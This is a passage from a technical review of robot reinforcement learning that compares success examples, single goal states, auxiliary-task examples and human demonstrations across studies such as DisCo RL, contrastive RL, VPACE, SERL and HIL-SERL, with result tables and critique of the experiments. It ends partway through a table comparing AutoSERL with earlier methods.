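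The matrix can also describe relationships between features. If the examples show items packed in a box that stands in a different place each time, the items' positions vary with the box's, and the reward is high whenever the items are in the box, wherever it stands. A single goal state cannot express this, because it is the extreme case of a distribution concentrated at one point, where every feature affects the reward.

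A single Gaussian would fail on the bookshelf. If half the examples show a slot at position 0 and half show one at position 10, the Gaussian's mean is 5, so the reward is highest between the slots, where another book may stand. Nasiriany and colleagues had a task with four acceptable locations, so they used a mixture of four Gaussians. For images, they fit the distribution to compressed codes from a separate network trained on 5,000 randomly collected pictures.

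The team tested each of the three versions on its own simulated task, with five seeds. The tasks were putting a red block in a box while ignoring three others, moving an object to any of four places, and moving an arm to a fixed spot using images with visual distractions. The method often matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward and consistently beat VICE, which often failed to learn. They suggest that VICE had too few examples, but that can't be the whole explanation, because VICE solved Singh and colleagues' simulated mug task in every run with only ten.

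These three tests have no single-goal baseline, but a second set of tasks does. One of those tasks was moving four blocks into a box, which the team divided into one sub-task per block. For each sub-task, they collected 30 to 50 pairs of states, with one state in each pair showing that block in place and the other showing the final arrangement. Given a new final arrangement, the method could use these pairs to infer a distribution in which one block is in its place and the rest can be anywhere. The policy then worked through the sub-tasks in turn.

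The single-goal baseline, HER, received the final arrangement and a dense reward based on the true state, but no sub-tasks. DisCo RL completed far more of the steps. Nasiriany and colleagues expected HER to be slower because it didn't have the sub-task examples, so at least part of the gap reflects the benefit of dividing a long task. To isolate the value of the distribution, they would have had to give a goal-conditioned policy the same sub-tasks, each as one state. They argue that this would be too restrictive, since such a state also fixes the positions of blocks the robot hasn't touched yet. The argument is sound, but they didn't measure how much the restriction would reduce performance.

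Eysenbach and colleagues point out that using a fitted distribution as the reward also rewards the collector's habits. With the 80/20 split in the shelf example, the reward at every step is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, higher for the high shelf than for the low one. More photographs of the same kind won't correct this.

### One goal and no reward

The best evidence for using a single goal comes from Liu and colleagues' 2024 work on contrastive reinforcement learning. Their algorithm trains two networks. One turns a state and action into a list of 64 numbers, φ(s, a), and the other turns a possible future state into a list of the same length, ψ(s′). The product φ(s, a)ᵀψ(s′) is a score for how strongly the action leads to that future state.

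The training data need no labels. The algorithm takes a recorded step, picks a state that came later in the same attempt, and mixes it with states from other attempts. It then trains the networks to give the later state the highest score. If that state scores 3 and three others score 0, the model gives it a probability of e³ / (e³ + 3), or 0.87. After training, the score approximates the logarithm of the ratio between a state's probability after the action and its average probability. An action that makes the goal five times as likely as usual scores about ln 5, or 1.6.

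Earlier versions of the method practised on a range of goals. Liu and colleagues had the robot aim only for the one difficult goal while it collected data, but still trained the policy on many goals from the recordings. The table gives the average number of attempts before the first success. The step counts are the number of attempts multiplied by the length of an attempt, which was 125 steps for the arm and 100 in the maze.

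| Task | Attempts before first success | Approximate steps | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 | 400,000 | no success in 75 million steps |
| Move a block between bins | 9,329 | 1.2 million | no success in 75 million steps |
| Insert a peg | 15,895 | 2 million | no success in 75 million steps |
| Spiral maze | 11,724 | 1.2 million | no success in 40 million steps |

Training eventually solved the arm tasks with every seed, though the methods varied between seeds. In the bin task, one policy pushed the block against the wall and flicked it over, while another picked it up and set it down gently. Like a set of success examples, the goal state specified the result but not how to reach it.

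Four of the baselines used other algorithms. Three were versions of soft actor-critic, with a sparse reward, a sparse reward plus HER, and a dense reward, and the fourth was a method that proposes intermediate goals. They rarely reached the goal, though the fourth had some success in the maze. The dense reward's failure is surprising because Liu and colleagues write that earlier methods had solved these tasks with dense rewards. Their baseline's reward rose during training, so the policy was earning reward without finishing the task. This is a common fault of shaped rewards, but one configuration of one algorithm doesn't show that engineered rewards can't solve the tasks.

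A fifth baseline used the same contrastive algorithm but practised on goals that a person had arranged from easy to hard. It did considerably worse than practising on the single goal. The easier goals were intermediate steps, not alternative ways of finishing, so this result isn't evidence against sets of success examples. Liu and colleagues didn't test success examples. RCE had also learned Meta-World's bin task, from 200 examples, but it was scored on the distance the object moved, while Liu and colleagues reported a success rate, so the two published results can't be compared.

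### Why it explores, and what later tests found

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, explained why aiming at one difficult goal makes a robot explore. At the start of training, the second network gives nearly the same numbers to every state, so every state resembles the goal. Training then teaches the network to tell visited states apart. The part of their numbers that they all share with the goal doesn't help with this, so it shrinks. Visited states therefore come to resemble the goal less than unvisited ones do, and the policy steers the robot toward the unvisited ones. Once the robot reaches the goal, the states along the successful route become more similar to it, and the policy repeats the route.

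This resembles VICE, which lowers the score of every state that the policy visits often, and MURAL, which gives unvisited states a moderately high reward. Here the effect comes from the learning objective itself, with no separate classifier or bonus. The team reproduced the effect in a version that has no neural networks and stores a short list of numbers for each state. When they instead stored one similarity score for each pair of states, the search needed about 100 times as much experience.

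The numbers for one patch of a maze were also altered to match the goal exactly. The policy kept visiting the patch, often detouring there even when it went on to reach the real goal. A policy can therefore exploit such an error here too, although the experiment kept the patch's numbers fixed, which prevented training from correcting it.

A goal image may show a goal that can no longer be reached, such as a slot that is now full. Liu and colleagues' policy headed toward an impossible goal in a maze, got stuck and left many places unexplored. In Bastankhah and colleagues' simplified version, the policy covered the whole maze and then wandered at random indefinitely. Neither experiment used images, but both suggest that a policy with an outdated goal won't settle on the nearest acceptable alternative.

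In *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, a separate team (Shen, Chuck and colleagues, 2026) has since tested the method on four other tasks, all from Meta-World, with five seeds. They also tested their own variant, which draws more of its training examples from moments when the gripper is near the object. They argue that the original method struggles with contact because an object sits still until the gripper touches it and then behaves differently, and few of the sampled futures show that change.

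| Task | Single-goal contrastive learning | Variant with contact weighting | Best sparse-reward method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | 43% | 44% | 0% |
| Pick and place | 27% | 57% | 0.4% |
| Push | 70% | 73% | 0.4% |
| Sweep into a hole | 81% | 93% | 2% |

These success rates are well below the reliable solutions that Liu and colleagues reported, though the tasks and training settings differ. The advantage over sparse rewards is clear. The variant's largest gain is on pick and place, but besides a goal it needs the object's position as a separate number and a person to specify the distance at which contact is likely.

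Shen and colleagues also trained policies in simulation to hit an air hockey puck to a chosen spot, then ran them on a real arm. The original method reached 5 of 20 goals, the variant reached 12, and the sparse-reward methods reached none. If the original and the variant were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. Shen and colleagues did not train on the real robot, because the method needs too much experience. If the robot ran at 70 steps a minute, as Singh and colleagues' arm did, the lid task would take about four days to reach its first success and the peg task almost three weeks.

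### When one goal is enough

One goal is enough when the finished state is nearly the same every time. This is true of all of Liu and colleagues' tasks, where the lid, block or peg has to end up in one predetermined place. One goal can also be enough when a person reduces it to the features that matter, as in air hockey, where the goal specifies only the puck's position. Nasiriany and colleagues note that choosing these features takes insight into the task and is very difficult with images, where no single pixel stands for the object's position.

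A set of success examples is needed when acceptable results differ in ways the robot can't or shouldn't copy. The bookshelf has several open slots, the red object changes size, and the box of packed items may stand anywhere on the table. A single goal image specifies the wrong task in these cases, even for a perfect goal-reaching algorithm, so better exploration doesn't help. Using one photograph also saves too little work to justify it, since taking 50 at ten seconds each takes about eight minutes.

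Single-goal learning is attractive because of the exploration it produces, but that exploration may not require having only one goal. Bastankhah and colleagues report that a small change to how the policy picks actions lets their simplified version of the method reach a distribution of goals. If this also works on a robot arm, a user could supply photographs of every open slot and keep the exploration. They showed it only in a small simulated setting and did not compare it with a success classifier.

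## Examples, expert trajectories and sparse rewards in one algorithm: the VPACE experiments

Liu and colleagues' simulated arm made thousands of attempts before it first completed a task. A user can shorten that search by supplying example states for each stage, such as one set with the gripper at a block, another with the block in its grip, and another with the task done. Ablett, Chan and colleagues built a method called VPACE on this idea in *Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples for Learning without Rewards or Demonstrations*, first posted in July 2024. Ablett and colleagues published a revised version in 2025 at ICRA, a robotics conference.

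The VPACE experiments also compare success examples, expert trajectories and the true sparse reward by training one algorithm on the same task from each, which the earlier work did not do.

### Practising the parts

VPACE trains a separate policy and critic for the main task and for each auxiliary task. Each pair has its own success examples and learns by SQIL's rule, which gives a reward of 1 to the examples and 0 to everything the robot records.

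A scheduler divides each episode into periods of fixed length and picks which policy controls the robot in each one. It picks the main task with a set probability p and each of the K auxiliary tasks with probability (1 − p)/K. With p = 0.5 and four auxiliary tasks, each auxiliary policy would run for 12.5% of the periods. The scheduler also uses a few hand-written sequences, such as reach and then lift.

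Every policy and critic learns from all the recorded steps, whichever policy produced them. If the grasping policy picks up a block and the scheduler then switches to the stacking policy, the stacking policy starts with a block already in the gripper, a state it might never have reached by practising alone.

The scheduler comes from the same group's earlier method, Learning from Guided Play, which used full expert recordings for each auxiliary task, whereas VPACE needs only the final states. In the earlier work, a scheduler that learned which task to practise next did no better than the random one, so Ablett and colleagues kept the random one.

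The published figure of 200 examples per task covers a single set, and the extra sets make the total up to five times larger.

| Environment | Main tasks | Auxiliary tasks | Examples per set | Examples per main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Panda arm with two blocks | 7 | release, reach, grasp, lift | 200 | 1,000 (400 for the reaching task) |
| Simulated Sawyer arm | 6 | reach, grasp | 200 | up to 600 |
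| Simulated multi-fingered hand | 6 | reach, grasp | 200 | 600 |
| Real Panda arm | 2 | reach, grasp | 50 | 150 |

The simulated Panda tasks share observations, so most of the auxiliary examples can be reused across tasks. Only half of the release set is specific to a task. A second task therefore needs about 300 new states instead of 1,000. In the other environments, observations differ between tasks, so each task needs its own sets.

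A person also has to choose the auxiliary tasks. Reaching, grasping and lifting are the stages a programmer would put into a dense reward for picking things up, so VPACE relies on some of the same knowledge. Ablett and colleagues argue that defining the stages is easier than writing the reward because nobody has to decide how much each stage should count. This is plausible, but they did not measure how long either takes.

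### When an unfinished state looks better than success

SQIL treats a success example as a state that leads back to itself, so its value is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. This is the highest value any state can have. A state one step short of success has a value of 99, and one ten steps short has a value of about 90.

The critic's estimates can break this rule during training. For a recorded step from s to s′, the critic learns the target γQ(s′, a′), where Q(s′, a′) is its current estimate for the next state. Suppose that early in training the critic values the finished task at 20, on its way up to 100, and wrongly values an odd arm position at 25. The target for a recorded step into that position is 0.99 × 25 = 24.75, which is more than the critic's value for the finished task, so the policy learns to seek out the odd position. This is the same kind of failure as classifier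 exploitation, except that the error is in the critic.

VPACE adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

penalty = λ · average of [ max(Q(s, a) − Q_max, 0)² + max(Q_min − Q(s, a), 0)² ]

The average is over recorded steps. Q_max is the critic's current average value for the success examples, and Q_min is the lowest possible reward divided by (1 − γ), which is 0 under SQIL's rule. The penalty is zero for estimates between these two limits.

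In the example, Q_max is 20. Without the penalty, the critic would converge to 24.75 for the step. With λ = 10, it minimises (Q − 24.75)² + 10 · (Q − 20)², which gives Q = 20.4. This estimate is still slightly too high, but the penalty has removed almost all of the false advantage. With λ = 1 the result would be 22.4, and with λ = 100 it would be 20.05. Ablett and colleagues tried all three settings on one of their harder tasks and found a negligible difference, so a user probably doesn't need to tune λ.

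RCE doesn't need the penalty because its label for a recorded step, γw/(1 + γw), is always below 1, the label for a success example.

Auxiliary tasks make the overestimation worse. When several policies take turns, the recordings contain many states that the main policy would rarely reach by itself, and the main critic has to value all of them. *Fast Reinforcement Learning without Rewards or Demonstrations via Auxiliary Task Examples* (Ablett, Chan and colleagues, 2024), a workshop poster about the same method, reports that the overestimates are largest in states unlike the training data.

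To check this directly, Ablett and colleagues ran each policy for one episode after 500,000 steps on Unstack-Stack, a task in which the arm has to take one block off another and then build a new stack. They compared the critic's value at every step with its average value for the success examples. The values stayed below the success level in both versions with the penalty and rose above it in both versions without it. With auxiliary tasks but no penalty, the average estimate was above the success level for the whole episode, so the critic assigned a higher value to every step of the attempt than to a finished task. One episode per policy is a small sample, but overestimates at every step are unlikely to be due to chance.

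| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Main task only | values rise above the success level | values stay below it |
| With auxiliary tasks | values above the success level throughout; can do worse than practising the main task alone | values stay below it; best method on most tasks |

So adding auxiliary examples to an ordinary SQIL program could make it worse. The two changes have to go together.

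Ablett and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, the penalty doesn't stop the algorithm from finding the best policy. The proof assumes fixed limits that match the lowest and highest possible values, and training labels equal to the true expected returns. The real algorithm uses a moving ceiling and labels that the critic computes from its own estimates, so the proof doesn't cover it. In the experiments, the penalty didn't reduce performance on any task.

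### Nineteen simulated tasks

The seven Panda tasks involve two coloured blocks and range from reaching for a block to inserting it into a slot with less than 1 mm of room. The Sawyer and hand tasks come from the 2021 RCE experiments and the benchmarks behind them. Each method ran with five seeds. Ablett and colleagues tested for success on the Panda tasks in 50 episodes every 25,000 steps. The Sawyer and hand tasks have no success test, so their results are returns.

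The VPACE experiments combined the auxiliary tasks and the penalty with three ways of labelling data: SQIL's fixed rewards, DAC's learned discriminator, and RCE. VPACE with SQIL's rewards learned faster and more steadily than any other method on most tasks, and had solved 18 of the 19 by the end of training. VPACE with DAC's discriminator also did well but usually needed more steps. RCE with auxiliary tasks did consistently worse than both and varied more between seeds.

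Auxiliary tasks helped most on the hardest tasks. Without them, DAC learned only the reaching task on the Panda arm. Ablett and colleagues attribute this to deceptive rewards, which the discriminator gives the robot for resembling the examples in ways that don't lead to success. Auxiliary tasks also helped RCE. On simpler tasks, neither the auxiliary tasks nor the penalty made much difference, so collecting the additional example sets would be wasted effort.

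The VPACE experiments involved some tuning. The length of the scheduler's periods, the use of multi-step learning targets and the treatment of the variety bonus differed between environments, while the other settings were largely the same.

### Throwing the hammer

High returns on the hand tasks can be misleading. In the original versions, policies could earn them by throwing the hammer or by hitting the door handle without grasping it. They could do this because each action specifies absolute joint positions, so a single action can demand a large, sudden movement. Ablett and colleagues write that such movements would almost certainly cause damage on a real hand.

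The VPACE experiments include modified versions of tasks in which an action specifies a small change from the current position, so a policy can no longer solve the task with one violent movement and has to handle the object.

The modification changed the ranking of the methods. In the original versions, SQIL with the penalty but no auxiliary tasks slightly beat the methods with auxiliary tasks, and plain SQIL did about as well as VPACE. Ablett and colleagues suspect this happened because a crude movement was enough. Judging only by the original returns, one would have concluded that auxiliary tasks don't help with a hand.

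It also affects how to read the 2021 results. Eysenbach and colleagues scored the original door and hammer tasks by return, and hammering was one of the tasks on which only RCE made progress. The return doesn't show whether that policy kept hold of the hammer. Success examples can't prevent a policy from letting go, since they show the nail in the board but not how it got there. A demonstration at least shows one acceptable way to drive the nail.

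VPACE failed only one task, the original version of moving a ball to a target with the hand. No method earned any return on it in 1.5 million steps. VPACE solved the modified version, which used small movements, measured rotations from the palm instead of the elbow, and left the joint angles out of the policy's input. Both versions used success examples as feedback, so on this task the form of the actions and inputs determined whether the robot learned.

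### A drawer and a door

The real-robot tests used three sets of 50 hand-posed examples, one each for the main task, reaching and grasping. Collecting all three sets took less than a minute. The policy received the position of the printed tag on the drawer or door, the gripper's position and how far its fingers were open.

The arm could move only along a line when opening the drawer and only in a plane when opening the door. In both tasks it could also open and close the gripper. Its starting position varied, at about 25 cm from the drawer's handle or 20 cm from the door's, and it took five actions a second. Ablett and colleagues reduced the arm's stiffness to a third of its default and halved its force limit, because a policy that is still learning will push against the furniture.

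VPACE learned to open the drawer in about 100 minutes and the door in about 200, or about 25,000 and 50,000 steps at the robot's real pace of about 250 steps a minute. The poster gives a similar range of one to three hours. Plain SQIL, with the same 50 examples of the main task, made slight progress but solved neither task.

SQIL's failure shows how hard it is to explore from examples alone. To open the drawer, the gripper only had to move forward, close and move back along one line, but the robot didn't find this sequence in the time available. VPACE differs from SQIL in having both the auxiliary tasks and the penalty. The simulated results suggest that it needs both, but the robot results can't show how much each contributed.

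The tasks are also easier than they sound. In the drawer task, VPACE received the drawer's position as a number and the gripper could move only along a line. It still used four times as many steps as Singh and colleagues' arm, which learned to push a mug onto a coaster from raw camera images in 6,200 steps. We can't rank the methods by these step counts, because the tasks and algorithms differed and Singh and colleagues' robot also had a person answering questions. But learning on a real robot still takes many steps, even with auxiliary examples.

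### The same algorithm with different feedback

Ablett and colleagues directly compared types of feedback on Unstack-Stack and on inserting a block into the slot. They changed only the feedback, keeping the scheduler, the networks and the penalty the same. All versions ran for 500,000 steps, which would take about 28 hours on a real robot at five steps a second.

| Feedback | Result |
|---|---|
| Success examples for the main and auxiliary tasks | best of the four |
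| The same, plus 200 states from expert trajectories in each set | lower peak performance |
| The same, plus the expert's actions in those states | lower peak performance |
| True sparse rewards, no examples | never completed the main task |

Surprisingly, the robot did worse with expert trajectories, even though they gave it more information. The drop was larger without auxiliary tasks.

Ablett and colleagues propose that intermediate states earn the same reward as final ones, an explanation that also fits the 2021 test with demonstration states. A robot whose gripper hovers over the first block can collect as much reward as one that has finished the stack, so the reward gives it no incentive to continue. A hand-written dense reward can fail in the same way, for example when a robot keeps collecting the bonus for touching an object and never lifts it.

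The penalty may also have contributed. Its ceiling, Q_max, is the average value of the states in the example set, which works when every state in the set is a success. Once the set includes early states that the critic values less, the average falls below the value of a finished stack, and the penalty lowers the values of the states that should rank highest. No published variant separates this effect from the first.

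The VPACE experiment is better evidence than the 2021 experiment. In 2021, Eysenbach and colleagues replaced the success examples with random states from demonstrations, which removed most of the finished states and all of the actions. Ablett and colleagues kept the success examples and added the trajectory states and, in one version, the actions too. Performance fell in both experiments, and together they make a good case against putting intermediate states into a set that the algorithm treats as successes.

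They make a much weaker case against demonstrations, for several reasons:

- Both tasks use the same simulated arm and the same two blocks.
- Two hundred states amount to only 40 seconds of movement at five steps a second, which is little for an imitation method.
- Labelling every demonstrated state with a reward of 1 is only one way to use a recording. Yu and colleagues trained a policy to copy demonstrations first and then improved it with a sparse reward. Real-robot systems that combine demonstrations with a success classifier avoid the problem too, because the classifier gives the intermediate states no reward.

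The examples for the Panda tasks also came from recordings. Ablett and colleagues used the final states of existing expert data from Learning from Guided Play, and trained policies had generated that data. The comparison therefore shows which states are useful to the algorithm, but it doesn't measure how much work a person would save by photographing results instead of demonstrating the task. The poster describes its finding that examples may outperform trajectories as preliminary.

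The sparse reward's failure is easier to interpret. This version had the same scheduler and auxiliary tasks, and the simulator supplied a correct reward for each, but it never completed the main task. Only DAC did as badly. VPACE has success data from the first update, whereas a sparse reward gives no signal of success until the robot succeeds by itself. Half of the data SQIL learns from consists of success examples with a reward of 1, so the critic can connect the robot's states to success as soon as the robot gets close to succeeding.

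This matches the 2018 and 2019 results, in which learned rewards beat the true sparse reward on tasks where a first success is rare. That doesn't mean the sparse reward describes the task less well. It would have been informative to keep the true reward and add the success examples to the replay buffer with their correct reward of 1. If that had worked as well as VPACE, the advantage would come more from having seen the finished state than from how VPACE computes rewards. The sparse version might also have succeeded with more than 500,000 steps.

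The comparison leaves out a dense engineered reward. The Sawyer and hand tasks come with one, which Ablett and colleagues used to score results, and they could have written one for the blocks from the same stages as the auxiliary tasks. This would have been the most useful addition to the experiment. A programmer who can name reaching, grasping and lifting as stages has already done much of the work of writing a dense reward, and the results on the 21 tasks don't show whether that person should collect 800 auxiliary examples or spend the time choosing weights.

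### Ten examples, a hundred, two hundred

Ablett and colleagues also reran VPACE on Unstack-Stack with smaller sets. They changed the main and auxiliary sets together, so the totals are five times the published numbers.

| Examples per set | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | the main experiment |
| 100 | 500 | negligible difference |
| 10 | 50 | slower learning and lower final performance |

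With 10 examples per set, VPACE did better than every baseline with 200, except VPACE with DAC's discriminator. Many of those baselines had only the main task's 200 examples, so 50 states spread over five stages led to better results than 200 of the finished stack. This is a strong reason for users with limited time to photograph the stages before taking more pictures of the finished result.

The test doesn't show where between 10 and 100 examples performance starts to fall. The real-robot runs worked with 50 examples per set, but none used fewer. In 2021, RCE needed between 1 and 100 examples depending on the task, so a sweep on one task is a poor guide to another.

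The success examples within each of the 21 tasks also look roughly alike. Ablett and colleagues say it isn't clear how well the method would handle several distinct kinds of success state, such as a book in any of four slots. A set of examples has its clearest advantage over a single goal in tasks like these. The team also trained only on positions and angles, not images.

### Why the 2021 ranking changed

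RCE beat SQIL on all seven tasks in the 2021 experiments, but in the VPACE experiments SQIL almost always beat RCE, including on the tasks used in both studies, and even without the auxiliary tasks or the penalty.

Part of the difference could have come from the observations. By default, the Sawyer tasks report the position of the gripper and the object but not whether the gripper is open or which way anything is moving, so two situations that need different actions can look identical. Ablett and colleagues gave every method the last three observations together and added how far the gripper was open. This improved some results and harmed none, but it made their tasks different from the 2021 versions.

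The VPACE experiments therefore included a rerun of the 2021 program on its original tasks. RCE did about as well there as in the VPACE version, or worse, so the new observations had not put it at a disadvantage. Adding multi-step learning targets to the 2021 program's SQIL brought it nearly level with RCE, so most of RCE's published lead over SQIL had come from that one setting.

The two papers also give different accounts of the loss used to train the 2021 SQIL baseline. Eysenbach and colleagues write that they used the standard critic loss. Ablett and colleagues report that the published code used cross-entropy, as RCE does, while the original SQIL uses squared error. With squared error, the value of success can rise to 1/(1 − γ), whereas the cross-entropy version gives success examples a fixed target of 1.

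Ablett and colleagues' own SQIL, which uses squared error, did better on average than RCE and the repaired cross-entropy SQIL. This lead is less certain than the near-tie between the latter two, because those ran in the same program, while the squared-error SQIL ran in another that may differ in more than the loss. Ablett and colleagues don't explain why squared error should work better. The squared-error version is also the one that overestimates values, which the penalty is meant to fix.

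The 2021 proof that RCE converges also contains a mistake. It treats RCE's updates as value iteration, which assumes the best possible next action at every step. RCE draws the next action from the current policy, so each update only evaluates that policy. Ablett and colleagues offer a corrected argument, in which a perfectly trained classifier gives the current policy's true value under the same implicit reward, and the policy then improves by choosing higher-valued actions. This argument still supports RCE when each round of training reaches its optimum, which a neural network doesn't guarantee. They suggest that the flaw may help explain RCE's weaker results, but this is not very convincing because the reward and the final goal are unchanged.

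The auxiliary examples and the value penalty made a larger difference on the hardest tasks than the choice between RCE and SQIL, so they matter more to someone choosing a method.

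## Success classifiers combined with demonstrations on real robots: SERL, HIL-SERL and successors

Without demonstrations, VPACE's robot arm took about 100 minutes to learn to open a drawer. In 2024 a Berkeley-led group kept the success classifier and added human demonstrations. Their arms learned from camera images to seat memory cards, plug in USB cables and fit a timing belt, mostly within two and a half hours per task. In these systems the classifier replaces the engineered reward, and the demonstrations replace the auxiliary tasks and exploration bonuses used in earlier experiments.

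### Labelling with a button

Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, released the basic recipe as free software. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, extended it into a system with the name HIL-SERL, which trains as follows:

1. The operator steers the robot through the task with a SpaceMouse, a knob that controls movement and rotation in all directions, while the cameras record. When the task is complete, the operator presses a button. Images from those moments get the label 1 and all others get 0.
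2. A success classifier trains on these images and then stays fixed.
3. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
4. The robot practises. It receives a reward of 1 when the classifier judges the task complete and 0 otherwise.
5. The operator watches the practice and takes over the controls when the robot gets stuck or heads somewhere useless.

A typical classifier needs 200 positive and 1,000 negative images, which take around five minutes to collect from about ten attempts of ten seconds each. That is faster than the 2019 method of arranging and photographing 80 finished scenes, but the 200 positives show only about ten separate successes, with some 20 nearly identical frames of each. The operator also has to be able to do the task with the robot, because many of the images come from wrist cameras, which capture a finished insertion only when the gripper is there. This removes one advantage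 of success examples, that people who can't operate the robot can still supply them.

The learning algorithm is RLPD, a variant of soft actor-critic that draws half of every training batch from the demonstrations and half from the robot's own experience. For the HIL-SERL task of fitting a solid-state drive into a motherboard, the 20 demonstrations contain at most 2,000 steps, while the robot collected 21,000 steps of its own. Ignoring human corrections, by the end of training each demonstrated step was therefore at least ten times as likely to be sampled as each of the robot's own steps.

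This matters most at the start, when the robot has not yet succeeded and so has no reward in its own experience. Every demonstration ends in success, so at least one demonstrated step in a hundred has a reward of 1, and the critic can propagate that value to earlier steps. With this task's discount factor of 0.97, a state 50 steps before success is worth about 0.22, and a state 100 steps before it about 0.05.

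### SERL: three tasks, 20 demonstrations each

In the SERL experiments, policies controlled a Franka arm using camera images and readings from the arm's own sensors. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained imitation policies on 100 expert demonstrations, five times as many as the reinforcement learning policies received.

| Task | Reward | Training time | Success | Imitation, 100 demonstrations |
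|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a component into a circuit board | hand-written, from the gripper's position | 20 minutes | 100 of 100 | about 10% |
| Route a cable into a clip | classifier | 31 minutes | 100 of 100 | about 20% |
| Move an object between bins | classifier | 105 minutes for two policies | 100 of 100 | about 59% |

The imitation figures are calculated from the reported ratios, in which reinforcement learning outperformed imitation by factors of 10, 5 and 1.7. The object task needed two policies, one to move the object to the other bin and one to bring it back, so that the operator didn't have to reset it. Luo and colleagues give the training time as 25 to 50 minutes per policy.

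The hand-written reward worked on the circuit-board task because the gripper held the part rigidly, so the gripper's position also gave the part's position. The gripper's position doesn't give the position of a flexible cable or a loose object, just as it didn't for the draped cloth in 2019, so the cable and loose-object tasks used a classifier instead.

Researchers at the University of Washington used the software on their own arm for a peg-insertion task. Setup took less than three hours, and with 20 demonstrations the policy succeeded in all 100 trials after 19 minutes of training. This is evidence that the method doesn't depend on one laboratory's equipment.

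The three experiments show that a hundred demonstrations are not enough for an imitation method. Every reinforcement learning run used 20 demonstrations, so the experiments did not test whether reinforcement learning needed them.

### HIL-SERL: the operator steps in

HIL-SERL added the corrections in step 5. The system stores each correction with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, so corrections are used as heavily in training as demonstrations. The operator intervenes often at first and less as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues advise against repeatedly using long corrections to steer the robot all the way to success, because this makes the critic overestimate the value of states early in training.

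Each of the twelve trained policies in the table succeeded in all 100 of its trials, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

| Task | Training time | Robot steps | Classifier accuracy | Imitation success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 32,000 | 97% | 29% |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 h | 21,000 | 95% | 79% |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 50,000 | 96% | 26% |
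| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 28,000 | 97% | 95% |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 h | 31,000 | 97% | 77% |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 h | 36,000 | 97% | 79% |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 h | 18,000 | 95% | 35% |
| Car dashboard, two arms | 2 h | 36,000 | 98% | 41% |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 43,000 | 99% | 79% |
| Timing belt, two arms | 6 h | 108,000 | 96% | 2% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 10,000 | a person judged success | 8% |
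| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 25,000 | 97% | 46% |

HIL-SERL's success rate was 100%, about double the imitation policies' average of 49.7%. It was also 1.8 times faster, taking 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6. Its discount factor rewards speed, whereas imitation learning trains a policy to copy a person and doesn't reward it for being faster.

### What equal human data means

For ten of the twelve tasks, the imitation baseline was HG-DAgger, which first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations. A person then watches the policy run and takes over when it goes wrong, and the policy learns to copy those corrections too. Luo and colleagues gave HG-DAgger the same number of demonstrations and practice episodes as HIL-SERL, and aimed for a similar number of corrections per episode.

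HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger therefore received roughly equal human steering, but HIL-SERL also had a success signal. Its classifier scored every step the robot took, so the robot could learn from its own failures and from successes nobody had steered, while HG-DAgger learned only from what the person did. The comparison measures what a success signal adds to demonstrations and corrections, not how success examples compare with demonstrations. Adding the signal doubled the success rate with roughly five minutes of labelling and no extra robot time, a large gain for the work involved compared with other results on success examples.

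Results differed widely between tasks. Imitation succeeded 95% of the time on the cable clip, where training with the classifier added five percentage points, but only 2% of the time on the timing belt. The Jenga and pan-flipping tasks give a person little chance to correct the robot mid-movement, so their baselines were policies trained to imitate 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively, without corrections.

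More demonstrations did not close the gap. On pan flipping, imitation succeeded 47% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 46% with 200. A diffusion policy, a type of imitation model that can represent several different ways of doing the same thing, was also trained on 200 demonstrations and succeeded 27% of the time on the memory card and 56% on flipping. For the dashboard, the paper gives 18% in its table and 28% in its text.

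### Without the person

Luo and colleagues also trained three of the tasks with less human help. The table also includes their results for IBRL, which combines an imitation policy with a reinforcement learning policy.

| Human input | Memory card | Dashboard | Pan flipping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations, no corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
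| IBRL, 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 75% | 0% | 95% | 57% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row is the most important result for anyone who hopes to train a robot from success examples alone, because the algorithm never learned to complete any of the three tasks even though it had a reward signal.

That doesn't rule out learning from success examples alone. HIL-SERL's reward is sparse, whereas the 2019 arm learned without demonstrations from a classifier that gave partial credit. The arm's tasks needed far less precision, though, and nobody has trained a robot on the memory-card task without demonstrations using a graded classifier reward or auxiliary examples.

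The second row shows that corrections help more than additional demonstrations. Ten times the usual number of demonstrations did not make up for the lack of corrections on the memory card or dashboard tasks. The experiment did not test corrections without any demonstrations, so it isn't clear how much the initial 20 to 30 demonstrations contribute once a person is correcting the robot.

HIL-SERL's lead over IBRL and similar methods seems to come from human corrections, although Luo and colleagues credit the way its algorithm uses human data. In their own comparison without corrections, where both methods had 200 demonstrations, IBRL averaged 57% success and the HIL-SERL algorithm 49%. Three tasks are too few to rank the two methods, but these results leave little evidence that the algorithm is responsible for the lead.

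Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, give further evidence that guidance is what is in short supply. A person judged success in all their experiments, so classifier mistakes can't explain the results. Their system, AutoSERL, replaces the operator's corrections with a program that compares the gripper's position with one recorded demonstration. If the gripper strays more than 2 cm from the relevant part of the recording, the program moves it back. If the gripper gets stuck near the object, the program retreats and replays part of the recording. The program stops intervening once the robot has completed an episode with fewer than ten interventions.

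| Task | Training time for SERL and AutoSERL | SERL, 20 demonstrations | AutoSERL, one demonstration | Time HIL-SERL needed for 50 of 50 |
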